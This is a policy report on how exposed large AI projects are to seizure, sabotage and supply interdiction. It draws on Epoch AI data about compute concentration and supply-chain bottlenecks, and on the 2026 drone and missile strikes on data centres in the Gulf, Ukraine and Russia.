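# How exposed large AI projects are to seizure, sabotage and interdiction

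## What does it mean to seize, sabotage or interdict an AI project?

An AI project is an organisation's or a state's effort to build the most capable AI systems, including the staff, computers, software and models it needs. A few companies run the leading projects. They train and operate their systems in very large data centres, which are full of specialised chips and can cost billions of dollars and draw as much electricity as a city. These sites are few, easy to see and impossible to move, so analysts of AI and national security have begun to ask how far others could take over a project, damage it or cut off its supplies. A rival state might do this, but so might the project's own government, a country that hosts its buildings, a thief, or an employee secretly working for someone else.

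Much of the current argument goes back to a claim by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a government project in the desert to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and say it would be "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". That may well be true of the compound, but it is harder to say whether it is true of the whole project, because much of an AI project can be located elsewhere.

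### The parts of a project

The physical core of an AI project is compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs the models. Most of it consists of AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. A site holds tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, mounted in racks and connected by a fast network so that they can work on one problem. The building that houses them has transformers, backup generators, pumps and chillers. The chips turn nearly all the power they draw into heat, and if the cooling stops they have to shut down within minutes.

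The network matters because a training run, the computation that produces a model, is a single job that lasts weeks or months. The chips process text and other data. At each step, the software measures how far the model's output is from the correct output, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, to reduce the error. The weights at the end of the run are the finished model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

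Some piece of hardware is always failing in a cluster of this size, so engineers regularly save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, and resume training from the latest one after a breakdown. Checkpoints also limit how much training an attacker can erase. Suppose a project is sixty days into a ninety-day run, saves a checkpoint every hour and sends each one to another city. Destroying the data centre would erase only about an hour of training. The project would also lose the hardware it needs for the remaining thirty days' work, which would take ninety days at a spare site with a third of the capacity.

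An AI project also includes its code, meaning the training software and the many small tricks that make it work, and the people who wrote it. The full list is long. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States could protect such a project, has separate headings for physical security, the hardware and software supply chains, energy, personnel, and the physical signals through which computers can leak information. Its executive summary describes current American frontier research as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, above all by the Chinese Communist Party.

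These parts are vulnerable in different ways. An attacker can destroy a building but cannot copy it, and the owner cannot keep a duplicate in a safe. Both the attacker and the owner can copy weights and code. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that because AI systems are software, an extra copy costs almost nothing once the first exists. A model of a trillion numbers at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Bombing a data centre therefore does not eliminate a model if its owner has stored the weights elsewhere. But Bostrom's near-zero cost excludes hardware, and weights are useless without chips to run them. A project that loses its buildings and keeps its weights is much better off than one that loses both, though it is still short of computers.

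### Three kinds of interference

Seizure means taking control of a project's sites, chips, models or staff, by law, force or theft. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how a US president might do this legally through the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defence. The result would be close to nationalisation, though the companies would keep their owners. She notes that whether this is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Stealing a model's weights also counts as seizure, even though the victim still has the original.

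Sabotage means damaging or degrading a project, openly or covertly, by physical or digital means. A missile strike on a data centre is sabotage, and so is a small change to the training code that makes the finished model worse.

Interdiction means keeping a project from getting what it needs, such as chips, power or parts. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) mentions a Chinese blockade of Taiwan as one way to slow American development. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

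A single action can be both a seizure and an interdiction. The Defense Production Act also lets a president control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if a government claimed most of the country's compute for its own project, it would in effect ban frontier training runs everywhere else. Seizing the chips would interdict the government's domestic competitors.

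### From Bostrom to the Manhattan Project analogy

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) raised the prospect of state interference before any AI project was large enough to be a military target. A state that believed a project was close to success might nationalise it if it was at home, or steal or destroy it if it was abroad. The motive came from the intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965. If AI systems did the research that improves AI, progress would become very fast. The first project to go through such an explosion might gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

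*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, reports his view that authorities could easily monitor very large projects but would struggle to trace small ones that were secret from the outset. Authorities might also fail to notice what was going on. Bostrom left open that a small team could succeed by combining insights from open research. So far the leading projects have been large, which is a large part of why attacking them has become a practical question. A participant in the same discussion, posting as Larks, made the still valid point that a country breaking away from a shared nuclear programme has to build reactors and find fissile material, while one breaking away from a shared AI programme might only need to steal some thumb drives.

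Ten years later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put a state-led project at the top of its key recommendations. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. In particular, it asked Congress for multiyear contracting authority, with money, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX Rating", a defence-procurement label that would put the project's orders for items in the AI supply chain ahead of other customers'.

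The recommendation names no site, although the Manhattan Project analogy suggests secret, fenced towns. In an interview with Axios, *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Commissioner Michael Kuiken said the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. The analogy fits better on spending. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the US government spent about half a percent of GDP on the Manhattan Project in its peak years, which would be $150 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

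A rival might attack such a programme instead of copying it because it fears losing its nuclear deterrent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who advocates such a programme, argues in the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of Situational Awareness that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage even against nuclear deterrents. He expects, for instance, sensors that can find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones that can disable missile forces. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that premise for the sake of argument and use it to argue against racing. If a finished superintelligence would cancel China's or Russia's nuclear deterrent, those states have reason to risk a limited war to prevent its development, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. They would have to strike before the system exists.

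Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this argument is conditional. If military benefits arrive gradually, other states can keep up by building their own systems and have little reason to launch a desperate attack. In 2025, those who accept the premise moved on to debating whether the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, an idea that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims that critics had conflated: that rivals' threats will in fact stop a unilateral American bid, and that people should want them to. Only the first claim depends on how exposed the projects are.

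### What "centralised" can mean

People on all sides of this debate do not always mean the same thing by a centralised project. A project can be centralised because one organisation runs it, because it sits at few sites, or because it depends on few suppliers. The historical Manhattan Project was a single organisation with major sites in Tennessee, Washington state and New Mexico. The Commission's programme would pay many companies, which could build wherever they liked but might all buy their chips from the same manufacturer. Forethought and Hastings-Woodhouse use centralisation to mean one organisation in place of several, while the compound in the desert illustrates a project with few sites.

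An AI project can be concentrated in one site, one organisation or one supplier, and each makes a different kind of attack easier. A missile needs a site to hit, a legal takeover is simplest when there is only one organisation to take over, and a blockade works on a shared supplier however many companies and buildings depend on it. Merging five companies into one therefore does not by itself create a better target for bombers, and spreading one company over twenty sites does not protect it from a chip shortage.

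### Four conditions

Interference works only if the outsider notices the project, decides to act in time, can reach the part that matters, and causes a loss that the project cannot quickly recover from.

Noticing requires an outsider to recognise that what goes on inside a building is a threat, which is hard to tell from a photograph because buildings that serve ordinary customers can look much the same. Deciding depends on warning time, the time between the first reliable sign of a threatening project and the last point at which interference would work. If the sign comes six months before that point, and a government needs four months to agree on a response and three to prepare it, the attempt fails even though the government saw the project. Katzke and Futerman's exceptions concern these two conditions. They think a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not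 grasp what superintelligence would mean, or secrecy works (which they consider unlikely at the necessary scale), or the rivals expect that they might win. A government with a fair chance of winning has less reason to start a war over the outcome.

How easily an attacker can reach an AI project depends on which part they target. Many weapons can hit a data centre, but there may be none that can hit a checkpoint stored in a vault at an unknown location. The loss is measured by how long the project takes to get back to where it would have been without the attack, which can be very different from how much the attacker destroyed.

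All four conditions have to hold for an attack to succeed, so confident claims of vulnerability are harder to sustain than they look. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is then 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 percent. The sentence about the desert covers noticing and reaching the project, but not whether a government would decide in time or whether the damage would last.

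How much each condition matters also depends on what the attacker wants. A rival state that wants to delay a project faces all four, and can measure success in months gained. To stop the project for good, it also has to keep the owners from rebuilding after a successful attack, either by striking again or by making them believe that it will.

A thief can copy a model's weights without reducing the project's capacity, and the project may not know it has happened. Backups that protect the owner against a bomb don't prevent theft, and may give the thief more places to look. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that private companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help. The copy loses value as newer models overtake it, so a thief who wants to keep up has to go on stealing or learn to do the research.

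Another aim is to take control of a project, and the project's own government can start most easily. It can demand information and has jurisdiction over the sites and staff, and its main obstacles are legal and political. A merger of AI projects would give it more leverage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that a government that later wanted to slow or halt domestic progress would then have fewer developers to coordinate. A foreign host country can also send in police, but what it gains depends on what the owner kept on site. It may get the chips without the model weights or the engineers who knew how to use the hardware.

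## How concentrated is frontier AI computing, and which parts are hardest to replace?

The most detailed public figures on AI sites come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maps them from satellite images and public records. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computers. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The five sites with the most power have 28 percent of the IT power.

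AI chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI measures each site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. The H100 is a widely used AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia. Epoch also records who uses each site, which is often someone other than the owner.

| Site | Place | Owner of the chips | Users | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
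|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

SpaceXAI is the AI business that Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired when it bought xAI. Anthropic develops the Claude models, OpenAI develops the ChatGPT models, and Cursor makes a programming tool.

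These numbers are estimates. The power that computers draw becomes heat, so Epoch's researchers estimate a site's power capacity by measuring the fans on its outdoor cooling units. When they know the number and type of chips at a site, they use a more reliable method, multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so it could rank first or third in the table instead of second. TechSpot reported that the cooling method alone can be off by a factor of two, depending on fan speed. The Colossus figures are more reliable because the company has disclosed its chips.

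The ranking also changes quickly. On 6 November 2026, New Carlisle was still first and Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts. Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have about 2,263 megawatts by 2028.

### What share one site holds

The largest site has a small share of the world's AI computing. In late March 2026, New Carlisle was the largest, with about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.4 percent of the roughly 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimated were operational worldwide. The record for a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, and the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so the largest site seems to be keeping pace with the total.

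Epoch AI estimated in *AI data centers* that 86 sites held 44 percent of world AI compute in September 2026. The rest is at sites Epoch has not mapped, many of them small, so even a list of 86 targets would leave out much of the world's compute.

Assuming American sites held about three quarters of the world's AI computing, as they did in early 2025, New Carlisle had between 4 and 5 percent of the national total that March. No Chinese site in Epoch's data comes close to the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 in January 2026, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. Epoch says it may have missed a large facility outside the United States, but public data show no single Chinese building whose loss would be decisive.

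The picture changes when the comparison is with a single company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used in December 2025, and dividing the site figures by those totals gives a rough measure of dependence:

- SpaceXAI used about 615,000 H100-equivalents, and its two Colossus sites, both in Memphis, had about 550,000. That is roughly nine tenths of its compute in one city.
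- Anthropic used about 1.19 million, of which New Carlisle supplied about two fifths. The estimate of Anthropic's total is loose enough that the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent.
- OpenAI used about 1.74 million. Abilene had about 250,000 at the time, or 14 percent.
- Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million. The largest Google site in Epoch's data that autumn had about 210,000, and DeepMind shares Google's machines with other parts of the company and with cloud customers.

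Anthropic has probably become less dependent on New Carlisle since then. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* cited outside forecasts that Anthropic would have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year, which would reduce New Carlisle's share to about a fifth. Part of the growth came from Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, a competitor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* notes that Anthropic agreed in May to use all of the site's capacity, so damage there would now hurt Anthropic.

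Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government able to give those five companies orders could reach all of that share, while destroying the five sites in the table would remove about a tenth of the world's compute, if the total has kept tripling every year. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a government could also act against them through the companies that rent it to them.

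### Why compute gathers at few sites

Training is the strongest technical reason to keep chips together. The chips in a training run have to combine their adjustments to the model at each step before they start the next. If half the chips training a two-terabyte model were in one city and half in another, and the two halves exchanged a full set of adjustments at each step, they would send about two terabytes each way. That would take 40 seconds on a line that carries 400 gigabits per second, and thousands of expensive chips would sit idle. Inside one building, thousands of short cables share the load. Engineers can lay more fibre or send less data, but Epoch AI says training clusters that span several campuses are uncommon and have been demonstrated only below the largest scale.

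Answering users' questions needs much less coordination than training. Each request goes to one copy of the model on a small group of chips, and the copies don't need to exchange data. A company could spread that work over fifty towns if it could get power in all of them.

Power is hard to get, so a company that has secured a gigawatt in one place has good reason to use it all there. Epoch AI finds many new American sites near major power infrastructure and fibre networks, and 15 of the 99 sites in its data are in Texas. xAI's two Colossus sites avoid waiting for the grid by relying mostly on their own power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that they have about 1.5 GW of generating capacity between them, mostly from gas and batteries on their own side of the meter, and that only Colossus 1 has a grid supply, of 300 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI put gas turbines just across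 the state border in Mississippi, possibly because permits would come faster there.

The last reason for this concentration is cost. Epoch estimated the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion in August 2026, when it had 946 megawatts of capacity. Few companies can pay that much, and putting more chips on one site saves them money because the chips share a substation, a network and a maintenance crew. But these savings don't force every company to use a single campus. Google has ample computing power, and Epoch lists more than fifteen Google sites, several of them in neighbouring parts of Nebraska and Iowa.

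### From the power line to the chip factory

Electricity reaches a data centre at high voltage, and transformers step it down to a level the equipment can use. Generators and batteries take over when the supply fails. A site that loses its transformers or its cooling stops, even if its chips still work.

An AI chip designer such as Nvidia sends its plans to a factory, which etches the circuits onto silicon. In a step called advanced packaging, another plant then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A shortage at any stage limits output, because a finished processor is useless without its memory. A memory shortage is holding back the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, for example. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times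 in 2028.

*America's Superintelligence Project* says that American data centres also rely on Chinese factories for key components. Moving that production to the United States would take years, as would moving chip manufacture and packaging out of Taiwan. Building a whole data centre takes less time. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation.

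| Link | Suppliers | Time to replace or add | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Usually one local utility | Often years for a large new connection; on-site gas and batteries can avoid the wait | Rule of thumb; Cleanview on the way round it |
| Large transformers | A limited number of makers worldwide | Roughly two to four years for the biggest units in the mid-2020s | Rule of thumb |
| Turbines and generators | Three firms dominate large gas turbines; many make backup generators | Years for a large new turbine, less for small or rented units | Rule of thumb |
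| Cooling equipment | Many | Usually months | Rule of thumb |
| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei chips provide the vast majority of AI compute | Weeks to three months to install, after the wait for delivery | Epoch AI on suppliers; Epoch AI on installation |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it | Years to add much capacity | Rule of thumb |
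| Advanced packaging | Mostly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC | Years to move elsewhere | *America's Superintelligence Project* on time |
| Chip factories | TSMC makes most advanced AI chips | Years; TSMC's first Arizona factory took from 2021 to late 2024 | *America's Superintelligence Project* and TSMC's own record |
| A whole site | Many builders | Just over a year to about 3.6 years | GlobeSt |

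The rules of thumb describe what a new customer can expect across the industry, and a big company with equipment already on order may do much better. The installation times come from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. It needed about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

The hardest part to replace depends on how much the attacker has destroyed. After damage to one site, the bottleneck is likely to be heavy electrical equipment. Chips are a much larger expense, but factories make them continuously and a rich customer can get priority. The owner may also be able to use a transformer meant for its next data centre, which would delay that project instead. These options don't help much if the chip factories themselves stop, because no company has a spare factory and every project that buys from TSMC would be short of chips at the same time.

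### How much damage a cheap attack could do

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote *America's Superintelligence Project*, run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They claim that relatively cheap attacks could physically damage a top AI data centre and disable it for months, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. They told the magazine that the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate, probably have the same weakness. Edouard Harris feared that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted" to the necessary standard.

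The claim rests largely on interviews. The brothers spent a year talking to more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and executives of companies that design and build data centres. They also toured data centres with former special forces operators to judge the security. This is a sensible way to find weak points, and people who regularly order transformers know the delivery times. But expert opinion about an outage is weaker evidence than a record of one. Gladstone also blacked out parts of the public edition, so outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning.

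Given the delivery times above, an attack could plausibly cause an outage of months if it destroyed equipment the owner had to order new. The delivery times do not show how easy such an attack would be, or how well the site could run on its remaining equipment. A campus with several buildings and separate power feeds might lose only a quarter of its capacity.

Others in the industry share the worry. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 percent in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. But the survey measures concern, and respondents can be right to worry without knowing whether repairs would take three weeks or nine months. The 2026 attacks on data centres are a better test of Gladstone's claim than the survey.

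### Losing a site and losing a project

If Gladstone is right that a cheap attack could close a site for half a year, the project's loss would depend on what the site was doing. Epoch AI's figures cover all uses of AI chips, and a large campus may train one model, run hundreds of small experiments and answer customers' questions on the same day. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

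A developer can therefore move work between sites. If OpenAI had lost Abilene at the end of 2025, it would have lost about 250,000 H100-equivalents. It was using roughly 870,000 to serve customers, so it could have kept its research at full strength by cutting the computing for customers by 29 percent. Customers and investors would have noticed. The replacement chips would also have been scattered across many sites, which suits small experiments better than one very large training run. The same loss would be much worse for a developer like SpaceXAI, which had very little computing outside Memphis.

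A developer that loses a site can also recover by renting compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so others had most of it. Renting it is expensive. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and by the time that deal became public, the hourly price of an AI chip had already risen about 30 percent in 2026. The supply available to rent may also shrink. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute, their compute grows a third faster than everyone else's, and within five years they have about 80 percent of the total. A developer that lost a large site then would find little left to rent.

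## What happened when data centres were attacked in 2026?

Until 2026, most claims about how easily an enemy could disable a data centre rested on expert opinion. That year Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres from the air. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October, and more followed. Microsoft reported that Russia had aimed some of its first cruise missiles of 2022 at Ukrainian government data centres, but in 2026 the attackers also targeted large commercial sites that banks, shops and households depend on.

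Most of these sites were ordinary cloud or telecoms facilities in or within range of a country at war. The attacks are good evidence of what drones and missiles do to such buildings, but weaker evidence about AI projects, because no attacker is known to have been trying to stop an advanced one. Ukraine's strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex come closest to such an attempt.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

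In late February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing and storage.

Drones directly struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a strike close to a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to AWS's account in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). News reports often describe this as Iran hitting three AWS sites, but it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site, according to Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, a Slovenian newspaper report.

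The outage was wider than either count suggests. AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, and keeps the zones apart so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. All three zones in the UAE had problems. In April a second zone failed in Bahrain, which took that whole region offline.

Mor and Kaushik report in *When data centres become targets of war* that Iran justified the attacks by saying American technology companies supplied the digital infrastructure that US and Israeli military operations relied on. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of 18 American companies they intended to target next, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle.

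AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires. *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) describes the resulting disruption to banking, aviation, logistics and stock trading. People in Dubai and Abu Dhabi reportedly woke up unable to pay for taxis or open their banking apps.

After the first Bahrain zone failed in March, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most did so before the second zone failed. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held exclusively in Bahrain or exclusively in one of the three UAE zones. It said the damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Reuters, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, The Times of Israel). AWS was still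 working on the other two UAE zones, and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

Some later attacks are harder to confirm. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* states as fact that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain data centres again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. *AI 심장도 전쟁 표적됐다… 데이터센터 몰린 수도권의 위험*, by the South Korean journalist 박, describes what seems to be the same attack as an unconfirmed Iranian claim. It adds that Dubai's authorities denied another claim, that an Oracle data centre there had been struck. A July hit would have made little difference to customers, since Amazon's Bahrain region had been down since April.

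The March strikes are the best available test of Gladstone AI's claim that a relatively cheap attack could disable a data centre for months. Mor and Kaushik put the cost of one of Iran's Shahed-136 drones at about $20,000, and AWS had not restored the sites more than six months after such drones hit them. That seems to support the claim, but Iran may have fired many drones for each one that got through, and AWS had little reason to hurry its repairs while Iran could strike again. Gladstone was also writing about American sites, which cheap drones launched from Iran's coast cannot reach.

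### The threat to Stargate UAE

Meanwhile, the UAE was building a site much more like those that AI developers use. Its planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi would draw 5 gigawatts, roughly four times as much as Colossus 2. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia among its partners.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location, near an air base that hosts American troops, was not public at the time, but two people familiar with the matter later confirmed it to Reuters.

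Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was quietly revising the whole plan (published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Four of its six anonymous sources expected the single 26-square-kilometre campus to become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings. The first phase would go ahead on its original site with some extra protection.

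G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the specifics were under continuous review, which does not contradict the report. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect the cost and schedule. Emirati officials began their review soon after Iran started firing at its neighbours, so the video probably did not prompt it. Construction seems to have continued through the fighting, since Just Security cites satellite images that suggest progress at the Stargate site.

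In mid-October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

### Kyiv in September

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centres in September. Its Defence Ministry says the sites it hit in Kyiv processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, supplied them with fast internet or carried communications for the country's security services. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a Russian report, lists these claims without independent confirmation. In The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*, Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War instead sees the strikes as part of a wider campaign to damage Ukraine's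 economy and make civilian life harder after Russia's offensives of 2026 failed.

On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data centre run by MiroHost, a company that hosts websites and registers domain names. Its staff had been sheltering elsewhere. Stokel-Walker reports in Scientific American that only about one client in twenty was affected, because MiroHost had already reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to back up its Ukrainian equipment. Oleksandr Olshansky, MiroHost's president, says the company in effect doubled its capacity to prepare for an attack.

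UTELS, an internet provider in the city, fared worse. An attack that day also hit its network equipment and disrupted the connections of around 100,000 households. Unlike a website, which can run from Warsaw as well as from Kyiv, a household's internet connection needs working equipment nearby.

### Russia's AI supercomputers in October

Ukraine retaliated between 8 and 18 October. Its drones struck three data centres owned by Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine as well as cloud, taxi and delivery services. They then hit a site owned by Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and one owned by VK, a social media company.

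The table draws on the companies' statements, press reports and outside measurements. Reuters covered the first four strikes in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* has details of the Kaluga site. João's *The Internet Brief #1* uses the data company IPinfo's regular checks of which internet addresses respond.

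| Site | Owner | Date in October | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo | Yandex | 8 | Fire; the site suspended operations | KSL |
| Kaluga | Yandex | By 10 | Several modules out of service | Tom's Hardware |
| Vladimir | Yandex | 11 | The site went dark | João |
| Balakovo | Sberbank | 14 | The bank reported no disruption | KSL |
| Near St Petersburg | VK | 18 | VK reported no disruption, but about a third of the usual addresses on one of its networks stopped responding | The Kyiv Independent; João |

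The Yandex strikes did the most visible harm. The share of Yandex Cloud addresses that responded to IPinfo's checks fell to about 30 percent of normal, and Russians had trouble with payments, banking and online services. Parts of the infrastructure were still recovering more than a week later. The evidence was much weaker for a viral claim that the strikes had halved Russian bot traffic. João found that the chart behind it mostly showed traffic from Yandex's own crawler, which collects pages for its search engine.

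The three Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models. The strikes are the closest thing so far to an attack on an AI project, and Reuters wrote that they appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions. Ukraine describes them as retaliation. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that his country always responds in kind, and an official familiar with the operation said that Ukraine wanted to show Russia that two could play this game, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026), an Armenian news report. Retaliation alone can explain why Ukraine chose Yandex, because so many Russians use its services every day.

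Neither Yandex nor Sberbank has disclosed whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said in mid-October that nobody really knew the extent of the damage, but that it was probably significant because two of the data centres were still off. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, expects the attacks to set back Russian AI development significantly.

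Even if Bendett is right, the effect on the leading AI developers would be small. The Council on Foreign Relations expects a minimal effect on the global race, and cites a Kremlin-aligned university that puts Russia three to five years behind the United States and China. Sberbank estimates a lag of up to nine months, but it develops one of the models in question. The hardware supports the longer estimate. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and Kaluga's 63 megawatts is about a twentieth of the power of Colossus 2.

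Sberbank's services kept running after the attack on its Balakovo data centre, which was not yet providing any of them. The site was still under construction, and its planned supercomputer was not due to start work until 2027. Sberbank's data centres may be better protected than Yandex's, as some Russian commentators concluded, but the lack of disruption after this attack is not evidence of that.

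### Aftermath in Russia and Ukraine

By November, Russian companies were looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. They had few options at home, because Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of unused data centre capacity and customers were already using nearly 90 percent of the country's cloud resources, according to industry sources cited in TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*.

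The Russian government has gained more power to seize domestic computing capacity while facing a threat of sabotage from abroad. President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centres to set aside 10 percent of their capacity for Russian information services. The owners can keep using it, but must hand it over within 24 hours if a government commission tells them to. A decree from August already allowed the state to take over the administration of poorly protected facilities.

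Russia continued its own campaign in early October, when it hit a Kyiv data centre belonging to the bank UkrSibbank. On the night of 2 December, its drones struck a data centre in Dnipro. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed that the Dnipro site gave Ukraine's forces communications and fast internet for processing intelligence and satellite images. CNews reported that the extent of the damage was still unknown.

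### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a data centre is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. Kubo Mačák, an expert on international humanitarian law, explained this test to mitk.am and thinks there could be a case for attacking a site known to store military intelligence or run military AI tools.

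Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Military use can make such a building a lawful target, but the attacker must still take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. The attacker also needs to know what the specific building does. Mor and Kaushik defend the substance of Iran's accusation by pointing to Amazon and Google's contract to supply cloud services to Israel, and to US military work with Anthropic's Claude on AWS. These facts about the companies do not show that the buildings in the UAE or Bahrain did any of this work.

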